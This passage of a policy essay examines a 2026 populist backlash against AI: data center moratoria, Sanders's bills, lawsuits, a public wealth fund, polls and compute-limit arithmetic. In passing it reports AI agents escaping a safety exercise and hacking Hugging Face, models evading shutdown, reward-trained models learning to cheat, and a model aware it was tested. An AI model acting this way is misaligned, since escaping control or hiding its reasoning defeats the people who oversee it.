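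Protesters may have caused part of the cost, however. They challenged permits in hearings and in court, and they pressed for stricter safety rules, which sometimes forced companies to redesign plants during construction. Delay is expensive when a company has borrowed the money. As an invented example, suppose a company has already spent $2 billion on an unfinished reactor, and the loan costs 10% a year. A three-year delay raises the debt to

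$2 billion × 1.1³ ≈ $2.66 billion,

a third more, before the plant has sold any electricity. Much of the construction cost came from other sources, such as poor management and a lack of standard designs, so it is hard to say how much the protesters added. They probably turned some doubtful projects into clear failures, but would have had much less effect on an industry with growing demand and cheap loans.

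France's experience supports this reading. The country also had large protests, but a state-owned company built most of its reactors in the same period, with cheap credit and few chances for opponents to block a permit. Public ownership protected nuclear power in France, but it was used to shut down the Shoreham reactor on Long Island, New York. Local officials refused to approve an evacuation plan for the finished reactor, and a state agency eventually took over the plant to close it. An owner's plans for a technology may therefore matter more than who the owner is.

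### How far the comparisons hold

These cases are famous because the conflicts were large, so they make conflict look more common than it was. Hobsbawm found that printers caused little trouble when power presses arrived after 1815, and that coal miners accepted new methods that didn't affect the most important job in the mine. Griffin compares how two regions responded to a machine that prepared wool for spinning. It met lasting resistance in the west of England, where it replaced men who did nothing else, but Yorkshire workers soon accepted it because the task was only one of several they did. Office workers who use AI for part of a varied job may likewise accept it, while translators or call center staff whose whole job disappears may resist.

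Voting rights also gave angry people another way to force a change. The Luddites and the Swing rioters broke machines partly because they had no peaceful one. Workers who lose their jobs to AI can vote, join unions and sue. This makes large-scale violence less likely, and a modern democracy could hardly respond with mass executions. But voting is less precise than breaking machines. The knitters at Bulwell could destroy the wide frames and spare the rest, while a voter has to choose a whole party, with its policies on taxes and immigration as well as AI.

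The largest difference is that people can use AI from far away. A railroad serving Illinois has to operate there, and a threshing machine has to be near the grain. A town that bans data centers can still lose jobs to AI running in another state or country. Something similar happened to the cloth industry of eastern England. Fear of the weavers in Norwich supposedly kept new machines out of the city. Over the following decades, mechanized competitors in Yorkshire took most of the region's trade. Other disadvantages contributed to the industry's decline, but local resistance could not protect the weavers from machines elsewhere.

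The data centers behind AI are less mobile. Like a reactor, a data center is a large, expensive structure that needs permits, a power line and years of financing. Opponents can delay it in many of the same ways, and delay may be even more costly because AI chips become outdated much faster than reactors. A company can build elsewhere, but it will have fewer choices if many places refuse at once. The nuclear case is therefore a better guide to fights over data centers than to fights over AI in the workplace.

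In the English and American cases, opponents had the most effect where the technology was barely worth its cost. Farmers gave up threshing machines when hand labor was cheap, and American utilities canceled reactors when demand was weak. The owners of railroads and cotton mills were making too much money to give up, so their opponents got regulation at best. AI companies expect enormous profits, which suggests that regulation of AI would be much easier to win than a ban. A ban could become easier to win if investors lost confidence, because protest and delay would then threaten projects that already had trouble raising money.

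Germany is the main exception, since its last reactors were still producing electricity at a reasonable cost when they closed. Opponents there had a party in parliament for decades and a disaster that seemed to prove them right. A disaster might come sooner for a movement against AI, but the movement would probably not have decades to build a party. But even a temporary success could matter more than it did in the past. The Swing rioters kept threshing machines out of many districts for about ten years, which had little lasting effect on farming. If AI could surpass human experts within a few years, delaying it by ten years would be one of the most important political decisions of the century.

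## What a populist government could do to AI

No movement against AI governs a country yet, but American politicians have already drafted much of what one might enact. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed bills to stop data center construction, ban the most powerful AI and give the public half of every large AI company. These bills show fairly precisely what restriction and nationalization could look like in law, though capture might not require a new law.

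### Local bans and a national moratorium

AI is easiest to restrict at the local level. Towns and counties control land use, so they can refuse a data center by changing a zoning rule or denying a permit. In November, voters in dozens of American communities backed such limits. States can suspend construction across a much larger area. By March 2026, at least 12 states and several municipalities had proposals for a pause, according to *Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez Introduce Federal AI Data Center Moratorium Bill*. But a company that one state turns away can build in another, so opponents also want a national moratorium.

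The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced on March 25, would bar anyone from starting, continuing or upgrading an AI data center. The ban would cover any site used to develop or run AI models at scale. It would also cover sites that can draw more than 20 megawatts and have either liquid cooling or server racks that use very large amounts of power, regardless of what the sites are used for.

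The bill would freeze the supply of computing power, but existing data centers could keep running, so companies could still train new models on the chips they already have. Training methods also become more efficient every year, as Barnett points out, so AI would probably keep improving for some time.

The moratorium is supposed to be temporary, but it has no end date. Congress would first have to pass laws that require government approval of AI products before release, prevent AI from displacing workers, and give the public a share of AI companies' wealth. New data centers would have to create union jobs, take no subsidies, get the consent of nearby communities, and leave electricity bills unchanged. One of the new laws would then have to end the moratorium explicitly. Congress could instead repeal the act, but opponents of repeal in either chamber could block that too.

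The bill would quickly affect other countries, because it bans exports of chips and servers for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws. At present, that probably means every country. Britain and the members of the European Union would lose access to American AI hardware until they passed similar laws.

The Senate sent the bill to its commerce committee. The Associated Press' *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) gave it little chance of passing either chamber. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version in June. The Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) lists nine cosponsors, so ten of the more than 200 House Democrats supported it. But Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House energy and commerce committee, also called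 for a national moratorium that week, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). He could chair the committee once Democrats control the House.

Some Republicans want a weaker moratorium. In *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026), Senator Josh Hawley says Congress should block further data centers until companies agree to pay for their own electricity and water and build their own grids. Companies could end Hawley's moratorium by agreeing to these terms, whereas under Sanders's bill they would have to wait for Congress.

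### The pause and the ban on superintelligence

In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a second bill that deals with AI models directly. It came after more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped a safety exercise in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Similar incidents also prompt the restrictions in CFG's scenarios.

*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause "advanced AI development" until a new federal regulator had rules and a review process in place. A cabinet-level agency would monitor the most capable models and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the corporate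 death penalty, which usually means the government dissolves the company.

Much of a ban's effect would depend on how it defines superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, applies the word to AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also includes AI that could plan and carry out the overthrow of the US government. This threshold is much lower than the one in *AI 2027*, and a strict regulator might decide that companies are already selling banned systems.

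The press release extends the ban to systems with dangerous abilities, such as evading shutdown commands, whereas in the summary the agency would supervise the removal of those abilities. A model that resisted shutdown in a single test might be illegal under the release but repairable under the summary.

The sponsors had not released the full text when they announced the bill, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that it was unclear how much support the bill would get. On the same day, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, proposed the Stop Rogue AI Act. According to Common Dreams, the act would have a federal agency publish voluntary guidelines for the safe use of AI agents.

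### What the new Congress can pass

Any bill that has not become law lapses when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The next Congress will be friendlier to them. *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years* (Lee, 2026) reports that Democrats had won 260 of the 435 House seats by December 4, with two races undecided. NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) lists seven Senate seats that they took from a 53–47 Republican majority. That gives them 54 seats, including the independents who caucus with them.

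President Trump can veto what they pass, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If every member votes, that means 290 representatives and 67 senators:

House: 290 − 260 = 30 Republicans needed

Senate: 67 − 54 = 13 Republicans needed

The House figure drops to 28 if Democrats win both undecided races. Overriding a veto would require every Democrat, about one in six House Republicans, and more than a quarter of Republican senators. The NOTUS count found few Republicans critical of AI, and most Democrats have not endorsed a moratorium. Congress is therefore very unlikely to pass any of Sanders's bills over a veto.

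Most bills would need Republican votes to reach the president, because ending debate in the Senate normally takes 60 votes. Taxes are an exception because the Senate can pass them with a simple majority under a procedure called budget reconciliation. This could help a future government enact parts of the wealth fund plan.

Smaller restrictions have a better chance. Trump said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto", but added that "at some point we'll probably make deals". Congress must pass 12 spending bills each year to fund the government, and Democrats could demand limits on data centers in return for their votes. A rule like Hawley's that makes companies pay for their own power would be an obvious choice, since many Republican voters dislike data centers. Committees can also question AI executives without the president's consent. A national moratorium or a ban on superintelligence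 would probably have to wait for a new president in January 2029.

### The lawsuit to stop frontier AI

A court could act sooner than Congress. On November 12, 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. The nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

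The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows courts to forbid unlawful or unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that they consider unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves
- developing human-level AI or superintelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
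- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

Much of the plaintiffs' case relies on the AI companies' own statements. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, who put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. It also cites Anthropic's warning to investors, filed two days before the suit, that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe.

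Such admissions may persuade the public more easily than a judge. Under this law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property, so the nonprofits argue that they had to divert resources to deal with the dangers of AI. The judge would also have to find that developing a very capable model is unlawful in itself, although no legislature has banned it. The hacking incidents are a stronger basis for the case because breaking into computers is already illegal, but a judge could respond by ordering better security. No court had ruled by the day after the filing, and appeals could take years.

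A lawsuit can change a company's behavior before any ruling. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT, and in September asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. After that request, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and said it would not resume until it had more safeguards, according to Reuters reporting cited in Bot Mutiny. The company had other reasons to pause, including the July hack.

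In a separate suit, plaintiffs accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI down. If the companies slow down together to satisfy the plaintiffs in the first suit, they could strengthen the case against them in this one.

### Half of every large AI company

Sanders introduced his most detailed plan for partial nationalization in the U.S. Senate on June 18, 2026. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would require any company with more than $200 million in annual revenue from AI to issue new shares to the government until the government owned half of the company. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million. Its existing owners would keep all their shares, but their stake would fall from 100% to 50%. The company would pay no cash. Each time it issued shares after that, even to its own employees, it would have to issue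 the same number to the government.

The plan would cover many companies besides OpenAI and Anthropic, because revenue from AI chips, data centers and advanced robots also counts. Companies such as Google, which have large businesses outside AI, would have 90 days to split off their AI operations, although big corporate breakups usually take a year or more. The split would give the government half of the AI operations and no share of the other businesses.

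Seven commissioners would cast the government's votes and choose its representatives on each company's board. Those representatives could put workers' welfare, public safety or the environment ahead of profit, and other shareholders could not sue them for it. With half the votes, the government could block any decision that needs a majority. It might in practice control each company, since it would need only one other shareholder's support to win.

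The US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, and this bill offers the owners nothing. Sanders calls the transfer a tax, but the owners would almost certainly argue in court that it is a seizure. The outcome is hard to predict because Congress has never imposed a comparable tax. Policy analysts quoted by The Center Square expect the plan to weaken American AI companies against foreign rivals and drive them overseas. The bill tries to keep companies from leaving by continuing to tax those that move abroad if their managers stay in the US.

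In early June, OpenAI's Sam Altman asked to meet Sanders and told him that he also wanted the public to own shares in AI companies but could not support 50%, according to Cappelletti and Kim. Sanders insists on half because he wants the public to have a say in the companies' decisions. The 2.5% that Altman has suggested would give the public some money but almost no influence.

Trump took up the idea the same week. He described a possible arrangement that "almost becomes a partnership with the American public" and said AI executives would probably visit the White House the following week to discuss it. When reporters pointed out that Sanders, a democratic socialist, had proposed something similar, Trump replied that their voters had economic views that "aren't that far apart". His administration had already acquired 10% of the chip maker Intel in 2025 by turning federal grants into shares,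 which did not require a new law.

By June 18, the White House had not said how large a stake in the AI companies it wanted or what it would do with the shares, according to Fortune (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favored a public wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, the new investment accounts for children. Sanders's bill had no cosponsors and, according to Roll Call (2026), was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress.

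A small stake with little voting power looks like the most likely form of public ownership before 2029, because the president and at least one major company have endorsed something like it. The larger plan may become harder to pass over time. Anthropic was preparing in November to sell shares on the stock market, and once pension funds and small investors own part of an AI company, many more people will oppose a tax that halves their stake.

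### What a half stake would pay each person

The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* puts the value of the public's half at $7 trillion and promises an annual payout of 5%. With a US population of about 340 million, that gives

$7 trillion × 0.05 ÷ 340 million ≈ $1,030 per person each year.

The table shows how the payment changes with the assumptions. The last row uses Altman's figure, applied to the same companies.

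| Assumption | Value of the public's shares | Payout rate | Yearly payment per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's estimate | $7 trillion | 5% | $1,030 |
| The companies triple in value | $21 trillion | 5% | $3,090 |
| The companies lose half their value | $3.5 trillion | 5% | $515 |
| The fund pays out only a 1% dividend | $7 trillion | 1% | $206 |
| The public owns 2.5% instead of 50% | $0.35 trillion | 5% | $51 |

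None of these payments would replace a salary. Giving everyone $1,000 a month would cost about $4.1 trillion a year. At a 5% payout, that would require a fund of about $82 trillion, nearly 12 times Sanders's estimate.

The payment also depends on how well AI shares perform. If they return 5% a year in dividends and price gains, a 5% payout leaves the value of the fund unchanged. At 8%, the fund grows by about 3% a year, and the payment rises to about $1,380 after ten years. At 2%, the fund shrinks, and the payment falls to about $760 over the same period. Sanders's office claims that the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if the companies lost value. The government would owe nothing, but the payments would still fall. If AI shares dropped by 38% during a recession, as the whole market does in Citrini's memo, each person would get about $640.

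The fund could have trouble raising the cash for its payouts. The bill bars payouts that would force the fund to sell shares, so the money would have to come mostly from dividends, and fast-growing companies seldom pay large ones. A 5% annual payout on $7 trillion would be $350 billion. To collect that much, the commissioners might have to press companies to hand over profits they would otherwise spend on data centers and research, which could slow AI development.

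Under the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, Congress would also have to approve the payments every year and could spend the money on health care or housing instead, although Sanders writes in his summary of the bill that the fund "will distribute" 5% of its value each year. Alaska, which Sanders uses as a model, has paid its residents from an oil fund for decades, but its yearly check fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025.

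### What the polls on ownership and a pause measure

Both of Sanders's main ideas appear very popular. In a survey of 1,690 American adults by the polling firm Verasight, 69% supported forcing AI companies to transfer half their stock to a public wealth fund (Stanciuc, 2026, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*). Verasight seems to have run the survey for itself rather than for a campaign group, which makes it more credible. With a sample that size, chance alone would rarely move the result by more than two or three points.

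The question probably matters more than the sample. Stanciuc's article discusses several objections to the plan, including property rights, the risk of discouraging investment, and doubts about the forecasts of job losses. Unless respondents had also weighed such objections, the 69% figure measures their first reaction to an attractive offer. Support would probably fall during a real campaign, when the industry could spend heavily to tell people that the plan threatened their pensions. The poll is good evidence that public ownership no longer shocks Americans, but weaker evidence that a referendum on it would pass.

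The figure for the pause deserves more caution. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) appeared on September 10, a week after the sponsors announced the bill without its full text, so voters must have been responding to a short description. Someone who likes the sound of a ban on superintelligence might feel differently about a definition that could cover a chatbot she uses at work. Without the poll's sponsor, sample size or exact question, the headline percentage can't establish how much support the pause has.

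A third poll covers only Democratic voters. The writer Chance Phillips, who favors nationalization, commissioned it from the Center for Strategic Politics. He described the results in Jacobin's *Public Ownership of Key Economic Sectors Is Popular* (2026). A slight majority supported public ownership of the railroads. For AI, he reports only that far more voters supported public ownership than opposed it, so many may have been undecided. Some may have hesitated because he asked about the government owning and operating AI, which goes further than a half stake.

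All three polls measure what people think, but not how much the issue matters to them. A Republican senator can vote against a policy that most of his voters like if few of them would punish him for it.

### Capture with and without ownership

David Sacks, the technology investor whom Trump made his AI adviser in 2025, has warned that state ownership of AI companies would fuse them with the government. His concern applies whichever party is in power. A government that owned half of a company would have a financial reason to protect it from competitors and from strict safety rules. The company would have a strong reason to please the officials who controlled half its votes, for example by helping them watch their opponents or win an election.

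Sanders's bill includes some protection against this. Commissioners would serve for five years, publish how they voted, and own no shares in AI companies. The president would have to choose them from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, and no more than four could belong to the same party. The president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

But a party that held the presidency and both chambers of Congress could still control the commission with four of its seven seats, and through it half the votes in every large AI company in the country. The limit on firing commissioners might not last. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down the same protection for the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. That agency had a single director, so the justices might treat a commission differently, but a president who wanted control would have good reason to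 test the limit.

Sacks's argument is weaker as a case for leaving things as they are, because a president can already put great pressure on companies the government doesn't own. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company could not restore until July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) also describes how OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. An executive order that month had called for voluntary early access to new models and disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice.

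The order shows how much an executive can do alone. Congress did not vote on the withdrawal, and the government did not need to own any shares. It was not a populist act, because the administration wants AI to develop quickly and no popular movement had demanded the order.

Export controls suit this purpose because they can also restrict who uses a product inside the US. US rules can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export even when that person is in the country, so a company that can't reliably tell its foreign users from its American ones may have to withdraw a product from everyone. Congress also exempted most export-control decisions from the lawsuits that companies ordinarily use to challenge federal agencies, although a company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution.

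The next president will inherit these powers in January 2029. A president who had campaigned against AI companies could use the powers to keep new models off the market while Congress debated a ban. One more interested in staying in office could approve models from friendly companies and delay models from others. Favoritism would be hard to prove, since the government can keep its reasons secret by citing national security.

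## Whether a backlash would make AI safer

A populist government could use all of these powers without affecting the most dangerous AI. Safety here means a lower risk of two kinds of catastrophe. One is misuse, in which people use AI to do enormous harm, such as by making a biological weapon. The other is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues its own goals and nobody can stop it. Saving jobs or keeping electricity cheap may be a good reason for a law, but neither lowers these risks by itself.

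### Why public anger might help

The argument that a backlash would make AI safer starts with competition. A company that slows down to test its models more carefully can lose customers and investors to companies that don't, so each may want everyone to slow down but refuse to go first. McGuire points out that the leading US companies already hold back their most advanced models for fear of misuse, but that nothing requires them to. When OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026, its rivals were free to continue. A law would bind all the companies, at least within one country.

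Barnett and Scher (2025) make this case in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to frontier AI. In their judgment, the present light-touch approach carries a high risk of both misuse and loss of control, while a halt carries a low risk of both. They want governments to build an "Off Switch", meaning the laws, inspectors and technical tools needed to stop AI development "if and when there is political will to do so".

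Barnett and Scher address their plan mainly to national security officials. Voters could also supply political will, but few respondents in Jain's poll who thought extinction likely named AI as a top issue. Worries about jobs and household bills are easier to turn into votes, and a legislator elected on those worries can also vote for safety rules. Sanders's moratorium bill already combines economic worries with safety rules, since it makes government approval of AI products a condition for ending the ban on new data centers.

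Politicians do seem to respond to this kind of pressure. *AI populism's warning shots* (jasmi.news, 2026) recounts hearing on a visit to Washington in February 2026 that policymakers were too paralyzed to act. By late March, policymakers, labor unions, environmentalists and social conservatives were all hurrying to write AI plans. These are one writer's impressions, but they describe a change that came before any large wave of layoffs.

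### Why it might not

Much of the anger is not about dangerous AI. Voters who oppose data centers most often mention electricity bills, and a politician could satisfy them with a rule like Senator Hawley's, which would make companies pay for their own power. The companies would then train the same models at a slightly higher cost. Politicians can also use the anger to promote plans they already had. According to jasmi.news, AI has become a new reason for Sanders to propose single-payer health care and for the Pentagon to seek control over private companies.

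McGuire fears that if Congress keeps putting off regulation, it will end up with "a hastily designed reaction to a crisis" that fails to protect Americans and ruins US competitiveness. He would prefer that Congress act now, with government safety tests before release, as for medicines, and income support for displaced workers. His warning is a convincing argument for starting early but a less convincing one against the backlash. Congress had years to write a careful law without public pressure and did not do it, so the alternative to a hasty law may be no law.

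A law could also slow careful companies and leave the field to careless ones. As an example with invented numbers, suppose careful companies have an 80% chance of building superintelligence first, with a 10% risk of catastrophe, while careless ones would run a 30% risk. The total risk is

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%.

If a law slows only the careful companies, so that each group is equally likely to be first, the risk rises to 20%. But if the delay also gives researchers time to cut both risks by a third, the total falls to about 13%. So whether a restriction in one country helps depends on how much safer AI becomes during the delay, which nobody can estimate confidently.

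Finally, safety could become one party's cause. According to Gage, the Public First super PACs believe that both parties have to take up the issue. But most of the Republicans they backed in the midterms lost, with Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska as the exception. If Republicans conclude that safety is a Democratic issue, a Republican president may end a pause immediately after taking office. A four-year pause could still be valuable, but companies might spend it preparing to resume.

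### Fear of the technology and fear of its owners

Gage's AI Safety faction fears advanced AI itself, while the AI Populists object to who controls it. If a publicly owned company built a superintelligence and shared the profits equally, that would address most of the populists' complaint. People who fear losing control of AI would be as worried as before, because public ownership doesn't make an AI system obey anyone.

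The two groups also distrust each other's money. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, while Guardrails Alliance, a populist super PAC, says its goal is "to make AI money politically toxic". Safety advocates did little to win populists over when they had the chance. A jasmi.news writer recalls telling some of them in early 2025 that she was interested in AI's effect on jobs, and they replied that they didn't worry much about short-term harms. Some of the same organizations now look for "strange bedfellows" to join them in calling for a pause.

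An alliance like this can hold together while both sides want to stop something, but it is likely to break when they have to decide what to allow. For example, someone who fears concentrated power may want companies to publish their models so that everyone can use them. But Barnett and Scher expect the open release of very capable models to make misuse much more likely, since anyone, including a terrorist, could use one to help make a biological weapon.

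### Five policies

The policies that a backlash might produce would affect catastrophic risk in very different ways.

| Policy | How it could lower the risk | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Local data center bans | They delay some new computing power | Companies build somewhere else |
| National moratorium | It limits the computing power available for research and training | Algorithms keep improving, and safety research loses computing power too |
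| Pause on frontier training | It stops companies from building more dangerous models before safeguards are ready | The legal limit misses dangerous models or encourages riskier training |
| Public stake | It gives officials votes they can use to delay a dangerous model | The government profits from faster progress |
| Rules on layoffs | They reduce sales of AI that replaces workers, and so the money for research | They don't apply to AI that companies use in their own research |

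### What blocking data centers would slow

An AI company uses its computing power to train new models, run experiments that might reveal better methods, and serve customers. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 4, 2026) that help show which of these uses a shortage would affect. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10²⁶ FLOPs (arithmetic operations) to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan credits better algorithms, which have contributed more to recent gains than larger training runs have.

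This seems to suggest that blocking data centers would achieve little. But Kaplan also thinks computing power may still be the most important resource in AI research, as the Chinese technology site 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Companies need it to run experiments, produce artificial training data, and do reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for success. Better algorithms come partly from experiments, so a shortage of computing power would slow the search for them even if every training run could go ahead.

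Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this search:

software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

Labor here includes work done by AI. Anthropic's spending on computing power grows about fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Suppose research computing power would also have grown fourfold, and a national moratorium held it constant instead. After one year the company would have a quarter of what it expected, and with the same labor its progress would run at

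(1/4)^0.45 ≈ 0.54,

or 54% of the speed it would otherwise have reached. After two years the figure would be 29%.

The company could partly offset this by taking computing power away from customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an illustration in which a company under no limits uses 66% of its computing power to improve its models' capabilities. Moving all the rest into that research would multiply the research computing power by only about 1.5, which would raise the first-year figure from 54% to 65%. No company could do this for long without losing its revenue. But even a partial shift would give the public less AI while secret research continued, which is close to the situation in *AI 2027*.

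In other models, a moratorium would slow AI more. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, conclude that the length of the tasks AI can complete grows in proportion to the growth of computing power. In their model, if computing power doubled each year instead of quadrupling, AI would take twice as long to double the length of its tasks. However, the model excludes by assumption the scenario that safety advocates worry about most, in which AI improves itself very quickly through software alone.

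Evidence from inside Anthropic is also disputed. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the speed-up. Larger training runs did not explain it. Tadepalli replies that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computing power for their experiments. Once he accounts for that, AI's share falls below half. If he is right, limits on research computing power would slow progress considerably.

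Some new algorithms also work well only in very large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a method that makes small runs 1.1 times as efficient and large runs four times as efficient. A company without new data centers would gain less from such methods, but Davidson thinks this effect is probably too small to stop AI from rapidly improving itself.

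A national moratorium would therefore probably hardly slow frontier AI in the first few months, but would slow it by a useful amount after a year or two. It would also take computing power from researchers who study how to control AI, as well as from those who make it more capable. When it ended, companies could apply several years of improvements in algorithms to a sudden supply of new chips.

### Where the refused projects went

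Local bans have this effect only if the data centers they block don't open somewhere else. jasmi.news reports that people in the AI industry say moratoriums just drive construction to other countries, or even into space, and adds that they are probably right. But these people want to build, and their claim is an opinion that isn't based on a count of projects.

Opponents have stopped individual projects. The largest was the Digital Gateway in Northern Virginia, with 22 million square feet of planned buildings. A court voided its rezoning in a dispute over whether Prince William County had given the public proper notice, and the developer QTS gave up in July 2026, according to All Virginia News' *Failed Digital Gateway data center project changed Northern Virginia’s future* (2026). That month the county's board voted against an amendment that would have allowed another massive data center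 (Williams, *Prince William County Votes Against Massive Data Center Plan*, 2026). Amazon also dropped plans for four data centers in Northern Virginia (Tom's Hardware, *Amazon bows to local backlash over AI data centers*), and homes and other buildings will take their place.

Developers withdrew in other states too. Energy Storage Solutions abandoned a $19.2 billion campus in North Carolina after delays, local resistance and doubts among investors (TMC Insight, 2026, *Energy Storage Solutions Drops $19.2 Billion North Carolina Data Center*). A much smaller proposal in Raleigh was also withdrawn (ABC11, 2026, *Raleigh data center proposal withdrawn after community opposition*). After a developer abandoned a data center in metro Atlanta, the landowner now plans to build housing (WSB-TV, 2026, *Developer abandons data center plan in metro Atlanta city*). In Illinois, a developer withdrew its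 request to rezone 186 acres for a data center (Dougherty, 2026, *Developer withdraws rezoning request for controversial data center in Hoffman Estates*). Diode Ventures canceled a project in Texas and blamed Governor Abbott's tougher position on rural data centers (Huff, 2026, *Texas data center project pulled after facing community backlash*).

These reports show that the projects failed at their original sites, but not whether the AI companies found computing power elsewhere. A developer may sell the land for housing and never build again, while the AI company that would have rented the building leases space in another state. The best available evidence is total spending, and Anthropic's kept growing fourfold a year through the months when these projects collapsed. This suggests that refusals had not yet caused a serious shortage, although scarcity can also raise prices, so spending could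 grow faster than computing power.

If a local ban sends the computers to another American state, the same company trains the same models under the same federal law, perhaps a few months later. If they go abroad, American inspectors may find them harder to monitor. The worst case for safety is that customers and researchers move to a foreign company that takes fewer precautions. The export ban in Sanders's moratorium bill might prevent some of this, but local bans have no such provision. Local bans could still have a larger effect if many places adopted them at once, but so far they look like a weak way to reduce catastrophic risk.

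### How to define a pause

A pause on frontier training addresses the danger much more directly, if the law can identify which training to stop. California and New York use a threshold of 10²⁶ training FLOPs to decide which models their AI safety laws cover. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, says that relying on this threshold would miss some capable models and that it left the July attack on Hugging Face outside the rules, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has proposed a threshold ten times lower, even though it expects the change to affect its own models more than most competitors'.

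A lower threshold would not hold for long either. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that training a model of a given ability takes about six times less computing power each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOPs today will need only 10²⁵ after

ln 10 ÷ ln 6 ≈ 1.3 years.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts catch-up progress at between 16× and 60× per year, which would shorten the time to between seven and ten months. A law with a fixed number would need frequent revision, and populist anger might have faded by the second revision.

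OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Kaplan finds the measure useful for research but sees serious problems with using it as a limit. OpenAI's o3 had a worse loss than its GPT-4.5 (0.902 against 0.876) but scored higher on Anthropic's index of general ability (149 against 137). A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

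Such a limit could even make AI more dangerous. Companies might respond by training smaller models and relying more on reinforcement learning, where a mistake in the rewards can teach a model to cheat. 机器之心 describes a test of four Claude models given the same later training. The smallest scored 3.19 for misaligned behavior and the largest 2.67, where lower is better. Kaplan treats this as preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the most aware that it was being tested. He also concedes that stronger models can do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan works for Anthropic, which would have to obey the limit, but his example from OpenAI's models doesn't depend on trusting Anthropic.

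Another approach limits the share of computing power that goes into making AI more capable. Dean and Larsen illustrate a cut from 66% to 20%, with 51% going to customers. In Tadepalli's model, this would reduce the speed of progress to

(20/66)^0.45 ≈ 0.58,

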